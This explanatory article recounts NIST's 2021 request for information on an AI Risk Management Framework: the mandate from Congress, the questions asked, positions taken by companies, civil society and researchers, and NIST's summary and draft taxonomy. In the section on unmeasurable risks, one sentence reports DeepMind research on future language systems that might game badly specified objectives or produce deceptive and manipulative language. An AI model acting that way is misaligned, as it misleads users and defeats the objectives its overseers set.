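# NIST's July 2021 Request for Information on an AI Risk Management Framework

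## What the notice said and what it asked

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance for organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate artificial intelligence systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 in January 2023. NIST had begun public consultation on the framework on July 29, 2021, with a request for information (RFI) in the Federal Register (2021), the US government's daily journal of official notices. In the RFI, NIST asked how it should build the framework, listed eight qualities it wanted the framework to have, and requested facts and views on twelve topics.

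NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, develops measurements, technical standards and guidance. It is "not a regulatory agency" (Breaking Defense, *HAC Pumps Up NIST Research on Emerging Tech*, 2019), and companies follow its Cybersecurity Framework by choice.

An RFI carries less weight than a proposed rule and comes earlier, usually before the agency has drafted anything. An agency that proposes a rule publishes the terms or substance of the regulation, takes comments, and must respond to the significant ones when it issues the final text. If the agency fails to respond, a court can strike the rule down. An RFI binds nobody, and the agency doesn't have to reply to commenters. NIST was therefore free to adopt, reword or ignore any submission, and the evidence of what it did is mostly in the wording of the documents that followed.

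### The mandate from Congress

The project began in July 2020, when the House Appropriations Committee directed NIST, in House Report 116-455, to set up a "multi-stakeholder process" to identify the steps needed to develop a framework for AI risks. The committee named risks related to "reliability, robustness, and trustworthiness". It gave NIST 180 days from the passage of the spending act to establish the process and asked for biannual updates until the framework was public.

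Negotiators changed this in the final agreement that December. Under the explanatory statement in the Congressional Record (2020), the purpose of the process became "the development of" the framework itself, rather than just identifying the necessary steps. The negotiators kept the 180-day deadline for setting up the process and expected the development to take several years. The president signed the spending act on December 27, 2020, so the deadline fell in late June 2021, about five weeks before the notice appeared.

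Directions of this kind guide an agency but are not statute. NIST's statutory duty comes from section 5301 of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed as part of the annual defence authorisation bill, over a presidential veto, on January 1, 2021, according to the law firm Wiley's *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*. The provision, now in the U.S. Code, gave NIST's director two years to "work to develop" a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" in collaboration with public and private organisations. It also required the director to update the framework periodically.

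Congress also fixed six points of content. The framework had to:

- provide standards, guidelines and practices for developing trustworthy systems, assessing their trustworthiness and mitigating their risks;
- establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness;
- provide case studies of its implementation;
- align with international standards, as appropriate;
- incorporate industry best practices and voluntary consensus standards, which standards bodies develop by agreement among their participants;
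- leave organisations free to choose their own information and communications technology products and services.

Congress had decided seven months before the notice that the framework would be voluntary. The word "voluntary" appears in section 5301, but in neither of the two passages on the framework from the spending process. A commenter who wanted binding rules could make the case to NIST, but only Congress or a regulator could act on it. Congress had also decided that there would be a consultation. According to NIST's chart of its duties under the act, section 5302 directs the agency to seek input from public and private experts and to allow public comment, as appropriate.

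NIST cited two further documents as consistent with the work. One was its own 2019 plan for federal involvement in AI standards, which an executive order on American leadership in AI had required. The other was the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress had created. The link to the commission is looser than the citation suggests. In the chapter summary *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the commissioners ask NIST to provide and regularly update standards, performance metrics and tools for judging how far a user can rely on an AI model, but they do not ask for a risk management framework by name.

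### Working definitions

NIST conceded at the outset that "there is no objective standard for ethical values", because such values rest on the norms and legal expectations of particular societies, and that a testable definition of trustworthiness "remains a work in progress". The notice also doesn't define "risk", although it does define risk management.

"Managing" AI risk meant identifying, assessing, responding to and communicating it. (Topic 1 also included "prioritize".) "Responding" covered five options familiar from general risk management: avoiding, mitigating, sharing, transferring or accepting the risk. NIST gave no examples, but a hospital considering software to read X-rays could avoid the risk by deciding against the software, or mitigate it by having a radiologist check every result. It could also share the risk by agreeing with the supplier that each will bear part of any loss,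 transfer it to an insurer, or accept it by going ahead knowing what may go wrong. Since acceptance counts as a response, an organisation could manage a risk in NIST's sense and still deploy the system without reducing that risk.

"Communicating" meant disclosing and negotiating risk, and sharing with connected systems and with the people involved in design, deployment and use. NIST also used "design, development, use, and evaluation" broadly to include buying, monitoring and maintaining AI systems. The intended audience therefore included a city government that only buys software.

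NIST divided the qualities of trustworthy AI into characteristics and principles. The *characteristics* were accuracy, explainability and interpretability, reliability, privacy, robustness, safety, security ("resilience"), and the mitigation of harmful bias and of harmful uses. The *principles* were transparency, fairness and accountability. Congress had listed twelve such qualities in section 5301 without dividing them. The notice included nine of these, omitting ethics, validation and verification, and added accuracy, reliability, accountability and harmful uses. NIST also asked whether stakeholders worked with other terms.

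### The eight attributes

NIST then described the framework it had in mind. The table pairs each of its eight attributes with the nearest requirement in section 5301.

| Attribute | NIST's explanation | Nearest requirement in section 5301 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Consensus-driven, with regular updates | An open process on the model of NIST's Cybersecurity and Privacy Frameworks | Collaboration with public and private organisations; periodic updates |
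| 2. Common definitions | A shared taxonomy and vocabulary of AI risk, including "trust" and "trustworthiness" | Common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness |
| 3. Plain language | Clear to senior executives, with enough technical depth for practitioners | None |
| 4. Adaptable | Fit for any size of organisation, sector, technology or stage of a system's life | No compulsory products or services (a partial match) |
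| 5. Risk-based, outcome-focused, voluntary and non-prescriptive | A catalogue of outcomes and approaches in place of uniform requirements | "Voluntary" |
| 6. Usable within an enterprise's broader risk management | Part of an organisation's existing strategy and processes | None |
| 7. Consistent with other approaches | Use of existing standards and tools; neutral between legal regimes | International standards, consensus standards and industry best practices |
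| 8. A living document | Updates as technology and understanding change; some matters may wait for later versions | Periodic updates |

Elham Tabassi, chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, told the news site Nextgov that the first draft and later versions "will be based on stakeholder input" (*NIST Prioritizes External Input in Development of AI Risk Management Framework*, 2021). The table shows how much of the outline was already in place by then. Commenters had the most room on matters Congress had not addressed, such as style, the fit with corporate risk management, and what a catalogue of outcomes should contain. The statutory requirement for case studies has no counterpart in either the attributes or the topics.

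The officials who introduced the consultation stressed different purposes. In NIST's announcement (2021), Deputy Commerce Secretary Don Graves tied the framework to American competitiveness in the global AI market. Lynne Parker, who directed the White House's National AI Initiative Office, spoke of AI that would "serve all people in responsible, equitable and beneficial ways". NIST included both aims in the notice and did not rank them.

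### The twelve topics

NIST said it wanted to understand the challenges that AI developers and users share, learn how far organisations already managed AI risk, and find the most urgent gaps that new guidance or research could fill. It invited responses from companies, civil society groups, universities, standards bodies, and governments at every level, including tribal and foreign ones. Respondents could also raise any other matter relevant to the framework.

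**Challenges (topic 1).** NIST asked what the greatest challenges are in improving how "AI actors" manage risk. This is the broadest of the twelve topics, since answers could range from technical problems such as testing to legal ones such as the lack of clear responsibility.

Topics 2 and 3 cover the characteristics and principles of trustworthiness, respectively, in nearly identical wording. In each, NIST asked how organisations "currently define and manage" the listed qualities and whether the list lacked anything important. Only people with experience of such organisations can answer the first question, but an advocacy group with no AI system of its own could answer the second as well as a large company.

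**Current practice, standards and regulation (topics 4 to 7).** In topic 4, NIST asked how far organisations had included AI risks in enterprise risk management, the oversight of all their risks together, alongside cybersecurity, privacy and safety. In topic 5, it asked for existing standards, methods and tools, and whether any of them already met the eight attributes. Strong evidence that one did would have weakened the case for a new framework, though Congress had ordered one regardless. Topic 6 covered how existing regulatory and reporting requirements, from local to international, relate to the use of such standards. Topic 7 overlaps with topic 5, but NIST used it to ask which efforts its framework should align with and support. Standards bodies and companies that operate in several countries were best placed to answer that question.

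**Inclusiveness and harm (topic 8).** NIST asked how organisations take account of the "benefits and issues related to inclusiveness", and how developers can reduce negative effects on individuals, groups and society. No other topic refers to such effects in those terms. With this topic, NIST invited evidence from people affected by AI systems as well as from those who build them.

Under topic 9, commenters could endorse, amend or reject the eight attributes. Objections to the word "voluntary", and to the other attributes that repeat section 5301, could change little.

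**Structure (topic 10).** NIST asked for effective ways to organise the framework and for existing models. It named two of its own frameworks as possible models, the Cybersecurity Framework and the Privacy Framework, and described their parts. Both centre on outcomes, arranged under *functions*, *categories* and *subcategories*. In the Cybersecurity Framework of the time, the functions were five broad tasks (Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover), and each subcategory was a specific result an organisation might aim for. *Profiles* record which outcomes an organisation achieves now and which it wants to achieve, and the difference can serve as a work plan. *Tiers* describe how fully an organisation has put the framework into practice.

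Commenters were formally free to propose a different structure, but NIST had presented its own candidate and described how it worked before anyone replied. A resemblance between the later AI framework and these two models is therefore weak evidence by itself that commenters shaped the structure.

In topic 11, on the workforce, NIST asked how the framework could help organisations recruit, hire, develop and retain people with the skills for AI work. The question calls for practical suggestions from employers and educators, and it goes beyond the usual content of a technical standard.

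**Governance and redress (topic 12).** NIST asked to what extent the framework should cover governance, such as the make-up of design and development teams, monitoring and evaluation, and "grievance and redress" (ways for people to complain and obtain a remedy). NIST assumed in topics 2 and 3 that trustworthiness belonged in the framework, but here it left open how much governance belonged there, if any, so a plain argument for or against including it was a useful answer. The punctuation suggests that the topic was added late, because the "and" that should introduce the last item comes before topic 11, which ends with a full stop as if it were the last.

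### The template and the deadlines

Commenters could reply by email or through the government's regulations website. NIST "strongly encouraged" them to use a template, a spreadsheet with a row for each of the twelve topics and another for general remarks. Englander and Wang (2021) and two colleagues returned a copy, *Comment Template for Responses to NIST Artifical Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. It has columns for the responder's name and organisation, the comment with its rationale, and a "suggested change", although the notice contained no draft framework to change. The group left the rows on workforce and governance empty, as the rules allowed. Dzombak, Krishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Comments on NIST AI RMF RFI*, filled in the spreadsheet and also sent their answers in prose "for readability".

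The template made it easy for NIST to sort comments by topic. It also encouraged people to divide an argument among NIST's own headings.

All submissions became part of the public record, and NIST warned in the template that it would post every relevant comment received by the deadline "as-is, with no edits or redactions". It told respondents to leave out confidential business information. These conditions limited what NIST could learn from topics 2 to 4, since a company that had found serious weaknesses in its own controls could report them only in public. NIST partly allowed for this by letting respondents describe practices at other organisations they knew, or give generalised information drawn from research, without having to state the type, size or location of the organisation they described.

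The original deadline was 5 p.m. Eastern time on August 19, 2021. NIST extended it to September 15 after stakeholders asked for more time. The formal notice of the extension, the Federal Register's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), appeared on August 24, five days after the original deadline, so NIST treated comments received in between as timely. The extension lengthened the comment period from 21 days to 48 and did not change the topics.

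Tabassi had told Nextgov earlier in August that NIST would hold a two-day workshop, "likely in September". In the bulletin announcing the extension, NIST (2021) scheduled the workshop online for October 19 to 21. Tabassi expected several drafts after that and thought version 1.0 could appear by the end of 2022, just within the two years Congress had allowed.

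## Who answered and what they wanted

### The commenters

NIST's *Comments Received for RFI on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* has 106 numbered entries. ACT | The App Association, a trade group, appears twice. Queer in AI asked NIST to remove its comment, so only its name remains.

According to the listed dates, 36 entries arrived by the original deadline of August 19 and 70 arrived later, including five on August 20 and 47 on September 15, the last day of the extension. Apart from one short comment by a private individual, every submission discussed below arrived after August 19. Some of their authors would presumably have met the original deadline if NIST had kept it, but the extension mattered most to the large technology companies and to the people who wrote about catastrophic risk.

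Companies and trade associations sent roughly half the responses. They included Google, IBM, Microsoft, several small AI firms, the American Hospital Association and the Recording Industry Association of America. Universities and their research centres sent about ten. Civil society respondents included the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, Mozilla and Color of Change. Individuals also responded, some anonymously. Government respondents included NASA, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and NÚKIB, the Czech cybersecurity agency.

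OpenAI, Anthropic, Facebook and Amazon have no entry under their own names, but John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed a submission with the researchers Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, Thomas Dietterich and Jacob Steinhardt. Trade associations may have represented some of the absent companies.

### Flexibility and existing standards

The large companies and their associations liked NIST's outline. None of those discussed here asked NIST to drop any of the eight attributes, and they mostly argued for keeping the framework flexible and close to international standards.

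Google's *Request for Information* (2021) argued that self-regulation and co-regulation, within the limits of existing sector rules, can adapt as the technology changes in a way that "static regulation cannot". It also warned that differing national approaches could slow development and keep products out of some countries. Google, Microsoft (2021) and IBM all referred NIST to the work of SC 42, the AI committee run jointly by the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC.

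The Information Technology Industry Council, or ITI (2021), a trade association for technology companies, pointed out that AI standards were still in development, while NIST's Cybersecurity Framework had drawn on standards with decades of practice behind them. Montgomery and Rossi (2021), in *IBM Response to NIST RFI*, expected the committee's standard for AI management systems in January 2022. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023, eleven months after version 1.0 of NIST's framework. Aligning the framework with international standards could therefore mean little more at first than using compatible terms and leaving room for later standards.

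ITI also asked NIST to test the framework before release through "policy prototyping", in which companies and officials draft rules together and try them in practice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework Request for Information* (2021) contains the same proposal in almost the same words, and the two submissions also share a passage on risks that cannot be measured. ITI's submission is dated a week earlier. These passages shouldn't count as two independent opinions, so counting the commenters who held a view would overstate its support.

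The business groups differed on workforce training. ITI wanted NIST to deal with it separately from the framework, while the Chamber wanted the framework to help turn AI work into a profession with defined roles and required training.

### Discrimination and rights

Rejouis (2021), writing for a racial justice organisation in *Comments of Color Of Change*, argued that algorithms already make important decisions about people's lives and cannot be trusted with them while bias goes undetected and uncorrected. Her examples were mortgage lending, which can shut Black buyers out of home ownership; school and university admissions; and medicine, where biased systems can deny Black patients treatment. Johnson (2021), a private individual from Cleveland, asked in *Comment on FR Doc # 2021-16176* that under-represented groups, including her own, have a say while the science is developing.

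Katie Zaback, one of four co-authors on the Englander and Wang submission, objected to the word "inclusiveness" in topic 8 because it plays down the harm. She wanted to replace it with "anti-discriminatory measures" and make these a requirement of the system. She argued that a face recognition system that performs poorly on Black faces doesn't meet its specification and is really a system for recognising white faces. On this view, a developer can't release the product first and treat equal performance as a later improvement.

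ITI accepted that bias is a risk but saw it as one consideration to weigh against others. It said there was no consensus on what fairness means in AI or on what counts as reasonable mitigation. Reducing bias usually takes more data about people, which conflicts with the privacy principle of collecting as little as possible. ITI asked NIST for a "helpful formula" for this trade-off.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because some forms of bias are much easier to measure than others. Microsoft said there had been significant progress in measuring whether computer vision systems work equally well for different people, which is Zaback's example, but that how to identify and reduce stereotyping or demeaning output was still a research question. Mitigation can also cause harm. DeepMind's *Request for Information* (2021), which the AI laboratory submitted only for itself and not for Google's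 parent company, its owner, cited the laboratory's own finding that attempts to make language models less "toxic" can make them worse at handling texts about marginalised groups and the dialects of those groups.

According to FedScoop, 34 organisations, including civil rights groups such as the NAACP and the Southern Poverty Law Center, sent a joint letter to a separate NIST consultation on bias in AI. The list of responses to the risk framework request therefore understates what NIST was hearing on the subject.

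### Measurement and engineering

Dzombak and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University thought the hardest task was getting people to see the whole system. Many organisations trace each risk from a single cause to a single effect, but the parts of an AI system interact and change over time, so fixing one weakness can create another.

They also argued that a framework can only implement principles that can be measured, at least qualitatively. For accountability, an assessor could check whether an organisation has a documented governance structure that assigns responsibility by role. They suggested basing the criteria on a *maturity model*, a scale from no organised process to a fully developed one. James Howard, another of Englander and Wang's co-authors, also proposed a maturity model, ranging from no risk management to a response framework built into the organisation's decisions. The Chamber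 asked for examples of such models by industry.

Howard called quantifying risk the greatest challenge, since some risks are too rare to have left any data and others are unknown. DeepMind asked for benchmarks for qualities such as safety and fairness, but said that measurement would not settle whether to release a system. No system is free of risk, so somebody must decide what is "trustworthy enough", and DeepMind wanted the groups most at risk to help set that threshold.

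Others questioned whether AI was the right category for measuring risk. In *Response to "Request for Information"*, submitted from Stanford and Johns Hopkins, Grotto and Falco observed that AI is one kind of digital technology and usually works alongside others. They wrote that Congress had in effect asked NIST for a framework for digital risks in general. The Chamber likewise wanted NIST to separate risks particular to AI, such as models whose performance drifts over time, from older problems that come with any digital system.

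Several respondents criticized NIST's division of trustworthiness into characteristics and principles. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce questioned why NIST classed privacy as a characteristic, and DeepMind suggested dropping the distinction.

### Does risk depend on the use?

Most of the companies thought the risk of an AI system came mainly from how people use it. Microsoft gave the example of a restaurant that buys its text analysis service. The risk is fairly low if the restaurant uses the service to find positive customer reviews, but greater if it uses it to scan job applications for key words. Microsoft concluded that the organisation deploying a system is best placed to identify and reduce risks, with the developer's cooperation, and that the framework should concentrate on the highest-risk uses so as not to hold back the rest.

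Montgomery and Rossi similarly wrote that many of the most significant risks depend on how a system is used. They wanted any duty to assess a high-risk system's impact before deployment to fall on its owner, by which they meant the organisation that adopts and deploys it. IBM and Microsoft sell general-purpose tools, so their customers would do much of the work under this arrangement.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that works to reduce risks from technology, including extreme ones. Its *Response to the request for Information* argued that assessing risk by intended use stops working as systems become more general. A developer can list the likely uses of software that reads X-rays, but nobody can do so for a model that handles many kinds of task, particularly if the developer releases it openly or other companies build products on top of it. FLI accepted that NIST had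 told organisations to consider secondary uses and misuse, but argued that a longer list of uses would not solve the problem. Organisations need a way to assess risk when they don't know how a system will be used, so the calculation should not require "use" as an input.

Six researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, made much the same argument in *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (Barrett, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021). They also found an inconsistency in the notice. NIST mentioned secondary uses and misuses in the background section, but limited the fifth attribute to managing risks for "intended use cases or scenarios". Their example of the trend was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which matched or beat specialised systems on some of the tasks those systems were built for. They recommended borrowing the "abuse case" from cybersecurity, in which the developer writes down,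 alongside each intended use, how an outsider or an authorised user might misuse the system, by accident or on purpose.

FLI's practical suggestions included guidance on knowledge limits (a system's ability to recognise cases it was not designed for or cannot answer reliably) and red-teaming (having testers try to make a system fail).

Both sides agreed that a customer's decisions are often, in Microsoft's words, "beyond the visibility of the designer". Microsoft inferred that the customer should lead, while FLI and Berkeley inferred that the developer needs methods that work without that information. Microsoft's answer is sensible for the restaurant but weaker for faults in the underlying model. Barrett and colleagues cited the possibility that one widely used model could fail in the same way in several critical services at once. Only the developer would be in a position to see the whole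 problem, because each deployer would see only its own part.

### Generality and loyalty

FLI and the Berkeley group proposed adding *generality* to NIST's characteristics of trustworthiness. FLI defined it as a system's place on a continuum from narrow to general AI, and cited research on measuring it. Signs of generality could include applying earlier learning to new tasks, performing well with few or no examples, working across text and images, advanced planning, and self-improvement. FLI thought more general systems need more thorough testing because their unexpected behavior may differ in kind from that of narrow systems.

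Generality fits awkwardly alongside characteristics such as accuracy and safety because more of it does not make a system more trustworthy. Barrett and colleagues therefore proposed an *assessment* of generality. The lack of an assessment is a reason to trust a system less. If the assessment finds high generality, the organisation should look beyond the intended uses, take a longer view and keep reassessing. Ideally, the check would take little time and effort for most systems and reliably identify the few that need more work. This partly addresses the companies' concern about burdening low-risk products, although neither group specified the test or the score at which extra scrutiny should begin.

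FLI's other candidate was *loyalty*, the degree to which an AI system serves a person's goals and interests. Developers decide what a system pursues, and their interests can differ from the user's. An AI financial adviser could be accurate and secure but still disloyal, for example if it favoured products that pay its maker a commission. FLI thought loyalty mattered most where AI assists or replaces doctors, lawyers, therapists and financial advisers, who owe their clients special duties. It wanted systems to disclose whose interests they serve and any conflicts of interest.

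Loyalty can be partial. A system could serve several parties, or put a rule such as respect for human rights law above its user's wishes. FLI offered a way to measure generality but not loyalty. It proposed loyalty as a characteristic in one comment and as a principle in another, which supports the complaint that NIST's two lists were hard to tell apart.

### Harm to society

The Berkeley group asked NIST to spell out what it meant by risks to society, and proposed three overlapping classes:

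- **Democracy and security:** polarisation, extremism, disinformation and social manipulation, as well as surveillance that suppresses dissent.
- **Human rights and well-being:** inequity, and harm to public health and the environment, including the energy that large models consume.
- **Global catastrophes:** harm to very large numbers of people through accidents, misuse or unintended effects, in the near or long term. One definition the group cited sets the scale at millions of deaths or trillions of dollars in losses.

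For the second class, the group suggested taking definitions from human rights law, where decades of treaties and court rulings have defined what privacy and non-discrimination require. This would give NIST an existing source for some of the terms Congress had told it to define, and partly answer ITI's objection that nobody agrees on what fairness means.

FLI argued that harm can reach the scale of society even when very few users suffer it. Its example was a social media service whose recommendations have negative effects on 0.1% of users by steering them towards polarising or radicalising content. Suppose the service has 200 million users:

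200,000,000 × 0.001 = 200,000 people affected

A developer could easily miss an effect on 0.1% of users. A trial with 1,000 randomly chosen users has about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of including nobody who is affected. The 0.1% was FLI's illustration, not a measured rate, but the arithmetic explains why FLI asked NIST for tools to assess aggregate effects as well as the effect on a typical user.

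Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, proposed a standard formula for ranking such risks:

Risk = Probability × Consequence

He wanted the consequence to include losses to society. For example, a failure might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a year and cost the company $10 million, but cost society as a whole $10 billion. If the company counted only its own loss, it would value the risk at $1,000 a year and might reasonably ignore it. The figure rises to $1 million a year when everyone's losses are included.

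### Risks that nobody can measure

Baum conceded that many developers are poorly equipped to estimate the probability in the formula for new or rare events, and suggested that they assess the factors that make such events more likely or more severe.

Two business groups, ITI and the Chamber, wanted the framework to acknowledge that some AI risks cannot be measured, and to offer reasonable steps for reducing them without limiting innovation or investment. Google wanted it to focus on risks that organisations can "effectively" estimate and mitigate. Their reason was that caution can also do harm. Google argued that declining to use an imperfect AI system may be irresponsible if it does better than current practice at a life-saving task.

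FLI replied, in effect, that uncertainty is no reason to leave out a risk of irreversible and catastrophic harm, and it criticised NIST's eighth attribute on that ground. At a minimum, it wanted NIST to tell organisations that such a risk may exist and needs more research. Google's argument is strongest where the alternative to AI has a known record, as in medical diagnosis. It is less useful for a new kind of system, because there may be no estimate of the harm to weigh against the benefit.

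DeepMind took a position between them. It wanted a flexible framework that encourages innovation, but it also asked NIST to promote early thinking about long-term risks from more capable AI. Its researchers had recently examined how future language systems might "game" badly specified objectives or produce deceptive and manipulative language. DeepMind wanted ethical review to begin when researchers design a project, well before anyone knows what products will result.

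### Avoidance, compulsion and governance

The Chamber objected to NIST listing "avoiding" risk as a possible response, arguing that no technology can be free of errors, though NIST had offered it as only one of several options. Barrett and colleagues wanted the framework to encourage organisations to avoid a system entirely where it poses unacceptable risks to rights, values or safety. Google's AI principles already listed four kinds of application it would not pursue.

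The Berkeley group also doubted that voluntary guidance would be enough to address harms to outsiders. Since Congress had already decided that the framework would be voluntary, they suggested supporting it with other measures, such as structured audits and certification before deployment in high-risk settings. Google and the Chamber preferred a voluntary framework because it leaves organisations free to adapt.

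The companies disagreed on topic 12, governance. ITI wanted NIST to leave governance out of the first version, which would already be long, and put it in a roadmap for later work. Google supported including it because systems generally pose less risk in organisations with clear oversight and continuing monitoring. Montgomery and Rossi agreed with including it but wanted to limit the definition to how organisations test, monitor and defend their measures for fairness, transparency and accountability.

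FLI and the Berkeley group asked for much more, including protection for whistleblowers. Barrett and colleagues argued that as systems grow more complex, developers may be among the few people able to judge the danger, and that those developers need someone outside the organisation to tell if their managers will not listen. Barrett and colleagues also wanted independent audits and a way for people to complain and get redress.

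## How NIST condensed the comments

On October 15, 2021, thirty days after the extended deadline, NIST published a summary analysis of the submissions and a draft taxonomy of AI risk. NIST intended both documents to inform a workshop that began four days later, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework Workshop Attracts 800+* (2021).

### The summary analysis

NIST classified the respondents by sector, matched passages from their submissions to the topics in the notice, and then looked for recurring themes. It settled on five themes and four sub-themes. The table shows where in the notice NIST had already raised each one.

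| Theme or sub-theme | Where the notice raised it |
|---|---|
| Common terminology | Attribute 2; topics 2 and 3 |
| Impact on society | Topic 8 |
| Structure of the framework | Topic 10 |
| Governance | Topic 12 |
| Metrics and monitoring | Monitoring in topic 12; no topic on metrics |
| *Sub-theme:* alignment with existing risk management | Topic 4; attribute 6 |
| *Sub-theme:* the AI life cycle | Attribute 4, in part |
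| *Sub-theme:* ethical principles | Topic 3 |
| *Sub-theme:* workforce roles | Topic 11 |

Most of the themes are shorter versions of NIST's own questions, as one would expect given that NIST asked about twelve topics, supplied a template with a row for each, and sorted the answers by topic. The list is therefore poor evidence of what commenters would have raised unprompted. Metrics is the most likely exception, since several commenters pressed NIST on measurement even though no topic asked about it. But NIST is a measurement agency, so it was always likely to notice those comments.

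None of the nine headings is about regulation, although NIST had asked about it in topic 6 and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had complained of a "growing patchwork" of local, state, federal and international rules. NIST left out material that did not relate directly to developing the framework. It needed some limit like this because it could not change the law. But NIST alone decided what counted as related, and some proposals were borderline. The Berkeley researchers, for example, had suggested audits and certification to make up for the weakness of a voluntary framework.

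NIST used words such as "numerous", "some" and "few" to describe how many commenters held a view, and gave no count for any theme. This is defensible, because an agency looking for good ideas can use one that only a single commenter raised, and the text that ITI and the Chamber shared would have distorted a count. But with 106 entries on the list, a reader cannot tell whether "numerous" means 20 or 70, or whether NIST counted shared passages twice.

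NIST chose the quotations to illustrate its themes, so they are evidence that somebody held a view, but not that the view was typical.

The bigger loss is that NIST seldom showed disagreement. A theme indicates only that commenters cared about a subject, even if they wanted opposite things. Google and ITI both wrote about governance, but Google wanted it in the framework and ITI wanted it left for later. ITI and the Chamber were similarly split on workforce training.

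Terminology is a subtler case, because the same commenter could both support standardization and urge caution about it. The Chamber supported common definitions and wanted NIST to align its terms with those that legislatures and standards bodies had already published. It also urged NIST not to set requirements yet around concepts the Chamber considered immature, including "explainability", "auditability" and "robust accuracy", and to concentrate for now on concrete harms such as unlawful discrimination. Someone who read only that commenters wanted common terminology would miss this second piece of advice, which bears directly on which terms NIST should define first.

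### Catastrophic risk and the swapped endnotes

NIST discussed low-probability, high-impact events under common terminology. The Berkeley group had presented global catastrophes as a class of harm to society and asked for guidance on finding and assessing them. This placement makes the subject look more like a question of what to call such events than of what an organisation should do about them. Still, NIST kept the subject, which a summary based strictly on how often commenters mentioned each one might have dropped.

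NIST evidently swapped endnotes 4 and 5 in its summary. Endnote 4 credits the U.S. Chamber of Commerce with the passage defining global catastrophic risk, but that passage is on page 7 of the Berkeley submission, and the Chamber's letter never mentions catastrophe. Endnote 5 credits Berkeley with a passage from the Chamber's answer to topic 5.

In that answer, the Chamber acknowledged concern that AI in health care, employment, courts and policing could endanger safety, privacy and human rights. It recommended a "risk triage", in which an organisation first decides whether a use is low or high risk and then applies a process suited to that level of risk.

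Academics, non-profits and a few AI researchers brought up risks to millions of lives, but the clerical mistake in the endnotes makes it look as if a large business lobby did. NIST had posted the submissions in full, so readers could check the quotations.

### The draft taxonomy

DeepMind had suggested dropping the division between characteristics and principles, but NIST tried to explain it, as the Chamber and the Berkeley group had asked. NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), written partly to "clarify the distinction", has three groups where the notice had two.

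| Group | Qualities | How to judge them |
|---|---|---|
| Technical attributes | Accuracy, reliability, robustness, resilience or security | Mostly automated measurement, against thresholds set in the system's requirements |
| Socio-technical attributes | Explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety, managing bias | Human judgement, sometimes with the help of measurements |
| Guiding principles | Fairness, accountability, transparency | Social values, which experts translate into technical requirements |

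NIST divided the qualities by how much human judgement each needs. It thought designers control the technical attributes directly and could, at least in principle, measure them the same way in any field.

NIST borrowed much of its reasoning about these attributes from how social scientists judge whether a study's conclusions are valid. *Accuracy* is whether a model has correctly captured a relationship in its training data. If the model does much better on that data than on data held back from training, it has probably learned quirks of the examples. A *reliable* model gives stable output when the input changes slightly, and its measurements are free from bias. A *robust* model also works in settings other than the one it was trained for. *Resilience* also covers hostile attacks and unexpected uses. NIST conceded that specific measures of resilience were still in development, and that current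 methods cannot guarantee that a model has found a cause rather than a correlation.

Among the standard measures of accuracy NIST listed precision, recall and the F1 score:

- Precision = correct alarms ÷ all alarms
- Recall = correct alarms ÷ all real cases
- F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose software reads 1,000 X-rays, 50 of which show a disease. On one setting, it flags 60 images, and 40 of them are real cases, so its precision is 67%, its recall 80% and its F1 score 0.73. On a more sensitive setting, it flags 120 and catches 48 of the 50 cases. Recall rises to 96%, but precision falls to 40% and F1 to 0.56. A hospital might well prefer the second setting despite its lower F1 score, because it misses two patients instead of ten.

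A computer can calculate all of these figures, but people have to decide which one matters and how high it should be. NIST made this point itself when it introduced the socio-technical group. This weakens the boundary between the groups, because the technical attributes also need the human judgement that was supposed to set the socio-technical ones apart.

NIST's draft usefully distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability, which are easy to confuse. *Transparency* is how much information is available, for example about the training data or about who made which decisions. *Explainability* is whether a user understands the model well enough to know what output to expect from a given input. *Interpretability* is whether the user can tell that the model is working as it should and what its output means for a decision. Under these definitions, transparency is necessary for interpretability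 but doesn't guarantee either interpretability or explainability. For example, a bank could publish every detail of its lending model and still leave a loan officer unable to predict its answers or judge whether a refusal was fair.

For safety, NIST used the example of the Food and Drug Administration, which convenes experts to set standards for new medical devices. The experts' judgment depends on the state of the art and on what society expects, so measurements can inform it but not determine it. NIST also accepted, as ITI had argued, that fairness and privacy can conflict, but it did not offer the formula ITI had asked for. It did not address a conflict the Chamber had described, in which detailed disclosures made to explain a system also help attackers copy the model.

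The draft is inconsistent in places. NIST first listed privacy among the broad social values, alongside fairness and accountability, and a few pages later placed it among the socio-technical attributes. The Chamber had asked whether privacy was a characteristic or a principle, and the draft supports either answer. NIST did the reverse with transparency, treating it first as a matter of how people perceive a system and later as a guiding principle. NIST also wrote in the text that nobody can eliminate bias entirely, but listed the attribute in a table as "Absence of Bias".

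NIST compared its groups with three existing sets of principles, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the European Union and a US executive order on federal use of AI. To make the comparison, NIST split the EU's principle of "diversity, non-discrimination, and fairness", putting non-discrimination in one group and the rest in another. It matched the EU's "environmental and societal well-being" to its own guiding principles of fairness, accountability and transparency, which do not cover the environment.

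Despite its title, the taxonomy classifies the qualities of a trustworthy system and treats a shortfall in any of them as a source of risk. It doesn't classify harms by type or by who suffers them. It leaves out the Berkeley group's three classes of harm to society and the proposals to add generality and loyalty. The notice had listed "harmful uses" among the characteristics, but the taxonomy has no separate item for them. Resilience covers hostile uses of a model or its data, but a perfectly secure face recognition system would pass every technical test in the draft even if a government used it to track dissidents.

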